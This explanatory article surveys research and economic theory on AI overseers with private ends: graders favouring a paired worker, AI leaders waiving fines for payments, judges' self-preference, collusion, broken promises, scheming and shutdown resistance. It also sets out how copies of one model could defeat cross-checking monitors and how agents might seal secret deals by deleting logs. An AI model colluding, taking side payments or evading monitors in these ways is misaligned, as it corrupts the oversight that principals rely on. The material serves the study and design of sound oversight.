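# Multi-agent AI systems whose overseers have interests of their own

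## Who oversees whom, and what counts as a private end

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI programs that act in the same setting, each with its own instructions and its own partial view of events. In many of these systems, some programs oversee others by assigning tasks, checking results, grading or fining them, and deciding which ones stay in service. Firms and public agencies work in a similar way, and they have long had the problem that the people who do the checking may have interests of their own.

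Suppose a company uses three AI programs to write reports for its customers and a fourth to grade them. Each month the company switches off the writer with the lowest grade. Under its instructions, the grader gets extra computing time for as long as one particular writer stays in use, perhaps because somebody paired the two for another job. One month that writer turns in the worst report. If the grader grades it honestly, the company will switch that writer off and the grader will lose its extra computing time.

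The company here is the *principal*, the person or organisation that the system should benefit. The writers are *workers*, AI agents that somebody oversees. The grader is an *overseer*, meaning any party, AI or human, that checks, grades, rewards, punishes or judges workers. A *private end* is an outcome that an overseer acts to bring about and that differs from what the principal appointed it to secure. The grader's private end is to keep the favoured writer in service.

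*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tests how a private interest affects an AI rater's judgement. Five AI raters score four candidates for a keynote speech, discuss them over two rounds and score them again. One rater has an undisclosed tie to the weakest candidate, and the gap between its scores and the other raters' scores measures how much the tie affects its judgement.

### Agents and the ways of combining them

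A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a text, which lets it answer questions, write code and follow instructions. A developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop, in which the model reads its instructions and the latest events and writes the next step, such as sending a message or placing an order. Other software carries out the step and returns the result to the model. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as systems that perceive, plan, use tools and act with little human intervention. An agent gets most of its information about its job as text, so an experimenter can often give an overseer a stake in the outcome by adding a single sentence.

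Developers can put one agent in charge of another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop, and later put a second agent, "Seymour Cash", over it as chief executive to increase the pressure to perform. Agents can also work as peers. In another Anthropic experiment, swarms of agents had twelve hours to write a text-based fantasy game, with each agent on its own virtual machine and all of them sharing a forum and a code store. Peers in such a group can check one another's work with nobody formally in charge. Agents that work together can also belong to different owners, as when one firm's buying agent deals with another firm's selling agent on a trading platform. These agents have no common principal, and an overseer supplied by the platform may answer to the platform's owner.

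A principal appoints an overseer because it cannot see everything. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why a supervising agent sees only part of what its subordinates do. Each subordinate has read material that the supervisor has not, the numbers inside the model that drive its behaviour are hard to interpret, and an agent may show only part of its reasoning or none of it. They call the supervising agent "the principal". Here it counts as an overseer because it also works for somebody, and the people it works for see only part of what it does for the same three reasons.

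### Where a private end comes from

The most obvious source of a private end is a payoff written into the overseer's instructions. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, told the AI leaders of five-player groups to maximise their own final payoff and let them fine members who gave too little to a common pool. Some leaders had no other aim. Others also had to maximise the group's earnings, and one version of their instructions explicitly told them to put the group first when the two aims conflicted. A salary can have a similar effect. In some of the games in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) paid a group's manager five extra tokens a round, which gave it a reason to stay in office unrelated to managing well. Such incentives suit research because the experimenter knows exactly what they are and can remove them.

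An overseer can also follow its instructions exactly and still serve the wrong party, because the company that runs it has its own interests. An app store that ranks music apps judges them on the user's behalf, and *Querying with Conflicts of Interest* (2026) cites the allegation that Apple reworked its ranking so that Apple Music came first and Spotify 23rd. Companies that run AI assistants now have a comparable interest. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), as of May 2026 advertisements could appear below ChatGPT's responses for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. This creates a motive for slanted advice but doesn't show that the advice is slanted. The same survey found that the advertisements were clearly labelled, and it found no publicly documented auction for space inside the answers. In laboratory tests, *Just Ask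 for a Table* (2026) reproduced sponsored recommendations across twelve models. A user's request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the effect on all of them, although harmful sponsored products remained a problem.

Training can give an AI system a tendency that nobody specified. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment in which a program learned to play a video game whose coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, because it had learned the wrong goal. Language models show tendencies that bear more directly on judging. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that, in word-association tests, models paired favourable words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with those of competitors. When the experimenters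 told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the false identity.

The remaining source is a relation that the overseer forms with those it oversees. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes an experiment to distinguish the effect of such a relation from that of a payoff. An agent may accept a partner's claim only on the basis of the partner's complete log, but it can earn a reward by accepting without one. Once the pair colludes, the experimenters either announce that the rewards have stopped or replace the partner with a new agent with no memory of earlier episodes. If the misconduct stops when the rewards do, that suggests the payoff caused it. If it continues without the rewards but stops when the partner is replaced, the relation is the more likely cause.

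### Private end, error and bias

Overseers also make mistakes that serve nobody's interests. An *error* is a wrong judgement with no consistent direction, and errors tend to multiply as cases get harder. A *bias* has a consistent direction, such as favouring long answers, but it doesn't change with what the overseer or its allies stand to gain. A private end produces judgements that do change with that gain. The skew disappears when the stake does, and if the stake passes to another party, the skew follows. A single wrong grade could come from any of the three, so identifying a private end requires comparing judgements of the same case under different stakes.

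*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) reports a nearly ideal test. So and Imas asked eight AI models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million, and the forecast either just cleared that figure or just missed it. Two sentences in the instructions determined whether the AI reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the forecast fell short, models reporting to the chief executive raised their recommended cut by 8.1 percentage points of the budget, compared with 4.3 points for those reporting to the auditor.

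That gap is statistically marginal, and two other comparisons are stronger evidence. For an equipment purchase that could not affect operating income, the bonus made no detectable difference, so general caution about a missed target does not explain the result. When the bonus belonged to a colleague of the chief executive, the shift fell from 12.2 points to 4.2. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect. So and Imas make no claim about intent, and the term "private end" does not require one, because it describes what an overseer's conduct tracks, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside the overseer.

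Baltaji and Varshney's fines pass a looser version of the test. Leaders that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and whose only goal was their own payoff fined members who contributed nothing 7.7 points on average, but 1.8 points if the member had offered them a payment. Misjudged contributions cannot explain the difference, since the contribution was zero in both cases. But the members chose when to offer payment, so the two groups of cases may differ in other ways.

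AI judges that favour their own answers are harder to classify. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 clinical questions and then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own model's answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. This bias looks like a matter of taste in answers, because naming the models slightly weakened it, whereas a judge trying to promote its own model should do so more effectively when it can see the names.

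Some self-preference may be plain error. A model that misunderstands a question will write a wrong answer and then vote for it for the same reason. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model, and judges often voted for that too. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in earlier experiments. Ansari and colleagues compare each judge with other judges, which does not rule out this explanation.

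The direction in which verdicts shift also helps identify a private end. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told AI judges in one condition that low scores would lead to the judged model being shut down, and in another that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The judges tended to be more lenient in both conditions, which the team attributes to a trained habit of avoiding conflict.

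### Collusion, defection and fraud

*Collusion* is coordination between two or more parties that benefits them at the expense of the principal or of third parties. A checker colludes with a worker if it passes the worker's untested code in return for good reviews of its own checking. *Defection* means benefiting from others' cooperation without doing one's own part. In the game of Seyedin and colleagues, an agent that keeps all its tokens still receives an equal share of the pool the others filled. *Fraud* is gain by deliberately false statements, such as a report of tests that nobody ran or a promise the speaker never meant to keep. One model in that game, Qwen, broke 13.3% of its explicit promises to contribute, but it would take further evidence to show that those promises were deliberately false.

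These forms of misconduct fit into a wider scheme in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents pursue and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules, which require drivers to pull over to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

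*Conflict*, in their broad sense, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Examples include wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake.

Their third category, *collusion*, is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, which began to spread widely in 2017, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. An overseer's private end can contribute to conflict or collusion, but strictly speaking it cannot cause miscoordination, which occurs only when everyone has the same goal.

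### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

Most of this research uses terms from game theory. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party, in points, money or some other unit. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each party, such that no party can raise its own payoff by changing only its own choice.

The *prisoner's dilemma* shows how an equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Two workers share a job, and each either does its half (cooperates) or leaves it undone (defects). The table gives one worker's payoff.

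| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| This worker cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| This worker defects | 5 | 1 |

If the other worker cooperates, a worker gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Each worker therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

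Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose another round follows each round with probability δ, and each worker cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Unbroken cooperation yields an expected total of 3/(1−δ). A worker that defects at once gets 5 and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation yields at least as much when δ is one half or more.

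An overseer can also make cooperation the better choice by fining defection. A fine of 3 cuts the payoff for defecting from 5 to 2 if the partner cooperates and from 1 to −2 if the partner defects, so a worker does better by cooperating in both cases. But if the overseer waives the fine in return for a payment of 1, a worker that defects on a cooperating partner keeps 4, which is again more than it would get by cooperating.

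The same numbers apply to two sellers who can either keep their prices high together or undercut each other. In this case, cooperating means colluding, and customers are better off if the cooperation breaks down.

AI agents do not always play as the table predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed in almost every round of the game that Seyedin and colleagues ran with no manager to punish them, although holding back had a higher payoff. Hammond and colleagues note that some decision theorists think an agent facing a near copy of itself should cooperate even in a single round, since the copy will probably make the same choice. Systems in which every agent runs on the same model come close to that case.

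### What each kind of evidence can establish

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) separates claims about what an AI model does, what its behaviour causes and why the behaviour happens. Claims about motive need the most support. To make them, researchers have to vary the incentives and test rival explanations. For example, models in some experiments resisted shutdown, seemingly to preserve themselves, but later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to finish a task. There are five kinds of evidence on overseers, and they differ in how far they can support claims about motive.

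- Economic theory proves what follows from stated assumptions, for instance which contracts leave an overseer nothing to gain by lying. It cannot show that AI agents satisfy the assumptions.
- Field studies of human auditors and inspectors record what overseers do when real money and careers depend on it, and they can establish causes where chance or a reform changed who pays whom. Their subjects are people, and the fear of prison or disgrace has no sure counterpart in software.
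- Experiments with AI agents can change one sentence and hold everything else fixed, which makes them good at establishing causes within their own set-up. Their rates travel badly. Anthropic warns that its own search for test scenarios deliberately looked for failures, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.
- Simulated societies show what can arise when many agents interact without a script. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), AI agents play a treasury, a parliament and other institutions, while the program that runs the world may not introduce corruption itself. So much happens at once in such simulations that it is hard to say which feature produced a given result.
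- Incidents in running systems prove that something happens outside the laboratory, but they seldom reveal why. An agent that deletes a user's files may be pursuing another goal, or may have misread or forgotten the request. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects such incidents, instructs its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt.

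## Theory of the overseer who can be bribed

Much of the economics of corrupt oversight builds on a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. It has a principal, a worker, and an overseer who may agree to stay silent in exchange for a *side payment* from the worker. A side payment is anything of value that one party gives another to change a report or decision. A bribe is the most familiar kind. Tirole asked how useful an overseer who is willing to make such a deal can still be to the principal.

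### Tirole's model

Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, restates a simpler version that Tirole published in 1992. A principal wants a worker to do a job. Say the job costs the worker either 20 or 30, and only the worker knows which. The principal values the job so highly that it would rather pay 30 every time than offer 20 and sometimes go without. A worker whose cost is 20 therefore gets 10 more than the principal needed to pay.

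The principal brings in an overseer to find out whether the cost is low. If it is, the overseer sometimes finds proof, but finds nothing if the cost is high. An overseer with proof can show it to the principal or hide it and claim to have found nothing, but cannot fabricate it. The worker knows what the overseer has found, while the principal knows only what the overseer reports.

The principal first offers both parties a contract in which their pay depends on the overseer's report and on whether the worker does the job. The overseer can then propose a private deal to the worker that sets what the overseer will report and the size of a side payment. Finally, the worker does the job or refuses it, the overseer reports, and the principal pays.

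The worker has a reason to bribe the overseer only when the overseer holds proof. Suppose the worker gets 30 if that proof stays hidden and 20 if the principal sees it. The worker would then give up to 10 for the overseer's silence. The overseer may receive less than the worker gives up, because the two have to disguise the bribe or because the worker pays in favours that the overseer values less than money. If any bribe loses 40% of its value for these reasons, the overseer can gain at most 6 by staying silent, and the principal can secure an honest report by paying 6 for each proof.

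A contract is *collusion-proof* if no side payment can make both the overseer and the worker better off by deceiving the principal. In Tirole's model, this requires the principal to pay the overseer at least as much for reporting as the worker can deliver in a side payment. If the reward is even slightly smaller, the overseer will hide everything it finds. For example, if the principal pays 5 per report, the worker can offer 9, of which 5.4 reaches the overseer.

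Now suppose that proof turns up in half of all tasks and saves the principal 10 each time.

| Overseer | Reward per report | Principal keeps, per report | Value per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Bribable, bribes lose 40% | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Bribable, bribes lose nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 |

An overseer who receives bribes in full is worth nothing to the principal, who must give up the entire saving to learn of it. More generally, the value of a bribable overseer is the frequency of proof multiplied by the saving and by the share of a bribe lost in transfer. These figures leave out the overseer's running costs. If those costs were 3 per task, only the honest overseer would be worth having.

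The result also depends on a rule that nobody's income can fall below zero. The overseer that receives 6 per report earns 3 per task on average. If the principal could charge it 3 per task for holding the post, the overseer would again be worth 5. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler considered a similar arrangement in which enforcers would have to post a bond. The result also depends on attitudes to risk. In Tirole's 1986 version, where no money is lost when a bribe is paid but the overseer and the worker both dislike risk, a bribable overseer still has some value.

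A worker can also pay the overseer in advance not to look, before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two types of collusion in a model of hierarchical agency*, modeled this deal and found that the principal can ignore it if looking is cheap and likely to turn something up. Otherwise, getting the overseer to look is a separate problem, which economists study with inspection games.

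### Hidden and forged evidence

Everything so far assumes that the overseer can hide evidence but cannot invent it. Economists call such evidence *hard*. An AI grader supplies hard evidence if it has to attach a failing test that the principal can rerun. A grader that only returns a mark out of ten can give a low mark whether or not it found a fault.

A reward for reports then gives the overseer a reason to make false accusations. The overseer in the example would earn 6 by claiming that the worker's costs are low, so it would make that claim on every task. Workers whose costs really are 30 would refuse to work for 20, and those tasks would not get done for the principal.

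*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) studies enforcers who can take bribes from offenders and can also threaten innocent people with a false report. Taking money to drop the threat is *extortion*, and carrying it out is *framing*. Both weaken deterrence because innocent people may also have to pay, which reduces the added expense of breaking the law. In one numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and enforcers catch 11% of offenders, so without bribery an offender would pay $1,100 on average. Offenders instead pay a bribe of $7,000 when caught, or $770 on average. Innocent people have a 3.3% chance of paying the same sum, or $231 on average, so breaking the law adds only $539 to a person's expected payment.

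Polinsky and Shavell derive two thresholds for the reward. Bribery stops when the reward reaches the fine the offender would avoid, minus the penalties both parties can expect for the bribe. Framing becomes profitable when the reward times the chance of getting away with it exceeds the penalty for a false report times the chance of being caught. In the worked example, a reward of 6 stops bribery even if nobody detects a bribe. If the penalty for a false report is also 6, the principal must expose at least half of all false reports to make them unprofitable. If the penalty is 54, exposing one in ten is enough.

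The reward needed to prevent bribery is generally higher than the largest reward that doesn't lead enforcers to frame innocent people. The best policy in their model is therefore to pay one of these two amounts and tolerate either bribery or extortion. They also found, to their surprise, that the state should not punish extortion. Fines that fail to deter it add to the costs of the innocent people who pay, and fines that do deter it lead enforcers to frame innocent people instead.

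An overseer can forge some evidence only with the worker's help, which places it between hard evidence and pure assertion. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, give the example of a blood test after a car accident. A police officer can ignore a tainted sample, but substituting a clean one is much easier if the driver cooperates. In their model, the worker either makes an effort or shirks, and the overseer sometimes finds proof of what the worker did. If the principal pays the worker only on proof of effort, a worker without proof will offer the overseer a share of the wage to help forge it.

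The principal can outbid this offer by rewarding the overseer for admitting that it found nothing. But an overseer that has genuine proof of effort can threaten to suppress it and collect that reward, so the worker has to pay for a truthful report. Khalil and colleagues conclude that the principal should sometimes allow bribery but never extortion. Bribery partly penalizes shirking because the worker who pays is one that cannot show it made an effort, whereas extortion takes money from a worker that did its job and gives it less reason to do so next time.

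This contradicts Tirole's result for simpler cases, that a principal loses nothing by considering only collusion-proof contracts. It also differs from Polinsky and Shavell's finding that it can be better to stop bribery and accept extortion. Polinsky and Shavell assume that honest officials can detect and punish framing, while Khalil and colleagues assume that no such officials exist.

Baliga found a way to use unprovable reports without any outsider, provided that the worker knows what the overseer knows. Both report at the same time, and if their reports differ, the principal pays neither. If both report proof of low costs, the worker gets 20 and the overseer gets its 6. If both report that there is no proof, the worker gets 30 and the overseer gets nothing. Hiding a real finding would gain the worker 10, but it would have to pay all of that to replace the overseer's 6, so it has no reason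 to try, and the principal does as well as it would with hard evidence.

Truthful reporting is an equilibrium of the scheme, but so is both worker and overseer reporting "nothing found" every time. Neither gains by switching alone, because mismatched reports pay nothing, and the worker prefers this equilibrium to the truthful one. The scheme also protects workers from false accusations partly because they can refuse the job, which an AI agent often cannot do.

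### Outside auditors and heavier penalties

One remedy is to have somebody check the overseer. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost shareholders nothing but may collude with the manager they audit, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may involve calling in the external auditor at random.

The worked example illustrates why random checks can be enough. Suppose an outside auditor rechecks half of the reports that found nothing, always finds hidden proof, and has the bribed overseer fined 6. Concealment then succeeds only half the time, so the worker will pay at most 5 for it, of which 3 reaches the overseer. The overseer's expected fine is also 3, so it gains nothing from the deal, and the principal no longer needs to pay for reports. If each outside audit costs 4, the audits cost 1 per task,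 and the overseer is worth 4 instead of 2. Checking more often would only add cost.

Harsher punishment for the worker helps less than it seems to because, as Kofman and Lawarrée point out, it raises the bribe the worker may offer and so makes collusion more expensive to prevent. Suppose the worker in the example also faces a shutdown that it would pay 10 to avoid. The overseer's silence is then worth 20 to the worker and 12 to the overseer. The shutdown brings the principal no money, so the principal would have to pay the overseer 12 for a report that saves only 10.

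Punishing the overseer can also backfire. In *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, Mookherjee and Png (1995) modeled an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and found that a higher penalty for corruption may lead to more pollution. One reason to expect this is that the prospect of a bribe gives the inspector a motive to look for violations, and a penalty that removes the bribe also removes the motive. They still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. Polinsky and Shavell note that this conclusion depends on the assumption that fines have no upper limit.

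The 1993 model assumes the outside auditor is honest, so it doesn't address who checks the auditor. In *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) dropped this assumption and let two bribable overseers check each other. Both see the same proof. If one reports it and the other hides it, the principal rewards the one who reported it and punishes the other. If their reports agree, the principal does neither.

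In the worked example, a worker with 10 to protect can offer each overseer at most 5. If the reward and the penalty are both 6 and bribes arrive in full, one overseer's payoffs are as follows.

| | The other reports the proof | The other hides it |
|---|---|---|
| This overseer reports the proof | 0 | 6 |
| This overseer hides it | −1 | 5 |

Each overseer does better by reporting the proof, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both hid it. The principal has put them in a prisoner's dilemma, and when they behave as predicted, it doesn't have to pay either a reward.

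Kofman and Lawarrée note that a second overseer costs money, that the scheme fails if the two overseers can communicate, and that repeated play makes collusion more likely. Sending the second overseer only some of the time saves money, but the worker can still bribe the overseers if they always know who comes first or never know. The principal therefore has to tell the second overseer its position on some occasions, without letting the worker know when. An overseer that knows it comes second can earn a reward by exposing the first, so it demands a larger bribe than the worker can profitably pay.

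Preventing bribery sometimes costs more than it saves. Kofman and Lawarrée's *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) considers a principal that cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, and so must reward both for refusing bribes. In the worked example, paying every overseer 6 per report yields 2 per task. Paying nothing yields 5 per task from honest overseers and 0 from the rest, which is better on average if more than 40% are honest. A company that doesn't know whether its AI grader would respond to a side payment faces the same choice.

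In all these models, the colluding parties can strike a deal whenever one would benefit both. Deals are easier to reach when each party knows what the other has to gain. Martimort and Laffont (1997), in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information*, analysed collusion between parties that keep secrets from each other as well as from the principal. Their analysis helps explain the costs of making side deals, which Tirole's model assumes. Polinsky and Shavell mention that an enforcer who overestimates an offender's wealth may hold out for more than the offender will pay, so that the deal falls through. A principal can therefore gain by limiting what the worker and overseer know about each other.

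### Carrying the theory over to AI agents

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba and colleagues argue that principal-agent theory applies to AI systems when agents have information that the delegating party cannot easily observe and goals that differ from that party's. Their example is a mine owner who cannot see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. Without such a find, the mine yields $500. If the miner's wage is fixed, the miner shirks and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

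Rauba and colleagues apply the same analysis to *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal does not share. In economic terms, an agent that secretly acts against its instructions is a case of moral hazard, or hidden action. If it behaves well only until it has won trust and autonomy, the problem is adverse selection, or hidden information about its type. They hope that economists' remedies for these problems will also work against scheming.

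Their account has only two levels, so nobody in it takes bribes to deceive someone higher up. They concede that "contract" has no clear meaning between language models, and suggest treating a model's release to the public as the equivalent. That is not enough for Tirole's model, which requires a contract with the overseer and a second, secret one between the overseer and the worker.

Economists also assume that each party maximises its own payoff, which language models may not do. Rauba and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that it is a useful simplification even for people, and that developers explicitly train models to optimise an objective. But training on an objective can leave a program with a different goal, as in the coin game, and some models cooperate even when defecting would give them a higher payoff. A designer can use the theory to work out how large a reward a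 payoff-maximising agent would need, but has to test a particular model to find out whether it responds to the reward at all.

In experiments, an AI worker can often offer its overseer points or tokens, and the leaders that Baltaji and Varshney studied fined members less when those members had offered a payment. Outside the laboratory, the payment could be computing time, a good review, or help in keeping the overseer in service. Khalil and colleagues allow for favours of this kind among human staff. But many AI workers can send their overseer only text. If a worker controls nothing that the overseer is disposed to seek, then in Tirole's model every bribe loses all its value in transfer, and the overseer behaves as an honest one would. Designers can often directly influence what a worker has to offer, for instance by keeping its reviews out of the decision about which overseer to retain.

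In Tirole's model, the reward is money, so each honest report costs the principal 6 of the 10 it saves. If an AI overseer responds to a score that the principal can award for free, the principal keeps the whole 10, and a bribable overseer is worth as much as an honest one. But free rewards don't prevent false accusations, and the principal has less reason to keep rewards small when they cost nothing.

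The parties to a secret deal also need their own way to enforce it, since no court will enforce a bribe. Most of the models assume that the parties keep their word. Polinsky and Shavell describe an inspector who takes a restaurant owner's money and then threatens to report the violation anyway. The inspector can reassure the owner by handing over the evidence, or by having a reputation for honoring such deals. AI agents could similarly delete a log, or use software that releases a payment only after the agreed report is submitted. Without such a device, they depend on promises, which language models sometimes break, including in deals over votes.

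Acemoglu's *A Dynamic Model of Collusion* shows that a monitor and a worker who deal with each other repeatedly can collude without a side contract if the monitor expects future gains from the relationship and the worker can credibly threaten those gains. An overseer may have such a relationship to protect if it keeps notes on its partners or meets them regularly on a shared forum, but not if it starts each task with no memory and faces a worker it cannot identify.

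Copies of one model may not need to bribe each other. A bribe makes up for what an overseer loses by staying silent, so it is needed only when overseer and worker want different things. If an overseer values the worker's gain exactly as much as its own, it will hide the proof without a bribe unless the principal pays it 10 per report. The overseer is then worth 0 to the principal, like one whose bribes arrive in full, but there is no bribe for an investigator to find. Two agents running on the same model don't necessarily have a common interest, though, since their instructions can be opposed.

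Copies also pose a problem for the scheme in which two overseers check each other. The scheme works because each overseer takes the other's choice as given, and reporting then gives it a higher payoff. An overseer that expects its copy to choose exactly as it does would hide the proof, because both get 5 if they hide it and 0 if they report it. A principal that relies on cross-checking therefore has a reason to use overseers built on different models, although models with similar training may still make the same choice.

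## Theory and training tests of the auditor's incentive to look

An overseer that would never take a bribe can still fail the principal by not checking. Checking takes a human auditor hours of work. For an AI auditor, it uses computing time or, during training, can lose points for false alarms. The auditor therefore has a private interest in avoiding checks. In an *inspection game*, a worker decides whether to break a rule and an auditor decides whether to check.

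### The inspection game and the penalty paradox

Suppose a worker gains 2 by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping tests it was told to run. A check always reveals the violation, and the worker is then fined 10. The auditor loses 1 for each check and gains 5 for each violation it finds. Both choose at the same time. Each cell of the table gives the worker's payoff and then the auditor's.

| | The auditor checks | The auditor does not check |
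|---|---|---|
| The worker breaks the rule | −8, 4 | 2, 0 |
| The worker complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell of this table is an equilibrium. The auditor has no reason to check a worker that always complies, but once the auditor stops checking, the worker does better by breaking the rule. Checking then becomes worthwhile again, so the worker goes back to complying. The only equilibrium is a *mixed* one, in which each party chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

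If the auditor checks with probability *a*, the worker gets 2 − 10*a* on average from breaking the rule and 0 from complying, so the worker is indifferent when *a* is 0.2. If the worker breaks the rule with probability *v*, the auditor gets 5*v* − 1 on average from checking and 0 from not checking, so the auditor is indifferent when *v* is 0.2. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of tasks and the worker breaks the rule on 20% of all tasks.

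Each party's odds depend on the other party's payoffs, so changing one party's fine or reward changes the other party's odds.

| | Tasks checked | Violations | Violations that nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Fine doubled to 20 | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Auditor's reward doubled to 10 | 20% | 10% | 8% |

A fine of 20 would deter the worker if the auditor kept checking as often as before. But the auditor would then find nothing, so it checks less often, until breaking the rule is again as attractive to the worker as complying. The principal saves on checks, and slightly more violations go unnoticed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this "paradox of penalties" to papers that George Tsebelis published in 1989 and 1990.

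Doubling the auditor's reward halves the violations without increasing the total reward the principal gives. The principal gives 10 on 2% of tasks instead of 5 on 4%, an average of 0.2 per task in both cases.

These results depend on several assumptions. The fine must not affect the auditor's reward. An auditor that kept half of every fine would earn 5 points from each at first and 10 after the fine doubled, so doubling the fine would halve violations. The auditor must also need hard evidence to collect its reward. If checks revealed only half of all violations, the rates of checking and of violation would both rise to 40%. If the auditor lost 3 points for every check that found nothing, violations would settle at 50%, because the auditor would check only when they were common.

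The equilibrium also requires that both parties know each other's payoffs and maximise their own. People meet these conditions only roughly. In the laboratory experiments that Agarwal and colleagues cite, heavier punishment led inspectors to check less, as the equilibrium predicts, but it also deterred offenders more than predicted.

### Committing to an audit rate

The paradox disappears if the principal can announce how often it will audit and keep to it. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) analyses this case for benefits, loans and tax relief, where applicants may lie about their circumstances. One example is the US Supplemental Security Income program, which pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable resources and cannot afford to verify every claim.

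Das and colleagues give an example in which half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to a payment of 2. Someone from the lower group who claims the higher payment receives 2 but loses 4 if audited. If higher claims are audited with probability *p*, lying yields 2 − 4*p* on average and honesty yields 1, so any audit rate above 25% makes everyone honest. At exactly 25% the two yield the same, and they assume that applicants then do whatever is worst for the principal, so 25% fails. No audit rate is therefore the best one, because any rate above 25% can be lowered slightly and still work with fewer audits. Their algorithm finds a policy as close to the limit as the principal likes.

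Das and colleagues prove that with commitment, a heavier penalty or a cheaper audit never leaves the principal worse off. If the penalty in the example doubled to 8, the principal could halve its audit rate to just over 12.5% and still face no false claims. Letting the principal see the claims before setting its audit rates brings no advantage under their assumptions, one of which is that no single applicant can noticeably change the overall pattern of claims.

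The commitment is hard to keep, though. When nobody lies, every audit costs money and finds nothing, so the auditor is again tempted to skip it. A company can set the audit rate in a program that picks cases at random, and an AI auditor with no access to that program cannot lower the rate. But the auditor may still approve a selected case without reading it.

### Who monitors the monitor?

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz asked what would give a monitor reason to monitor. They proposed letting the monitor keep whatever remains after everyone else is paid, so that a monitor that lets workers slack loses its own money.

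Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, objects that a monitor who keeps the surplus has a reason not to confirm good work. Suppose the monitor owes a worker a wage of 3 if it confirms that the worker made an effort. Once the work is done, the monitor can avoid both checking it and paying the wage by not confirming the effort. A worker who expects the monitor to do this will not make the effort. The objection fails if the two deal with each other repeatedly, since the worker can then retaliate. A more basic limitation is that a monitor who keeps the surplus has become the principal, so the arrangement doesn't help a company that wants the surplus for itself.

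In Roland Strausz's 1997 paper on delegated monitoring and related work, the principal hires a monitor because it cannot commit to checking. As Agarwal and colleagues summarise this work, a supervisor with rewards of its own can restore the commitment. In the inspection game, this works because a principal that does its own checking is motivated only by what a discovery is worth to it, but it can pay an auditor more than that. If a discovery is worth 2 to the principal, violations settle at 50%. If the principal hires an auditor and pays 5 for each discovery, they fall to 20%. However, the worker can now try to bribe the auditor. Rahman adds that Strausz assumes the monitor's findings can be verified, so the principal can tell a real discovery from an invented one.

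In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) rejects the common view that an equilibrium enforces itself because nobody gains by departing from it. That holds only for moves that the rules allow. In the inspection game, the auditor can only check or not check, but a real auditor can also report a check it never made, and somebody has to prevent that. If this takes a second guardian, the second needs a third, and so on without end.

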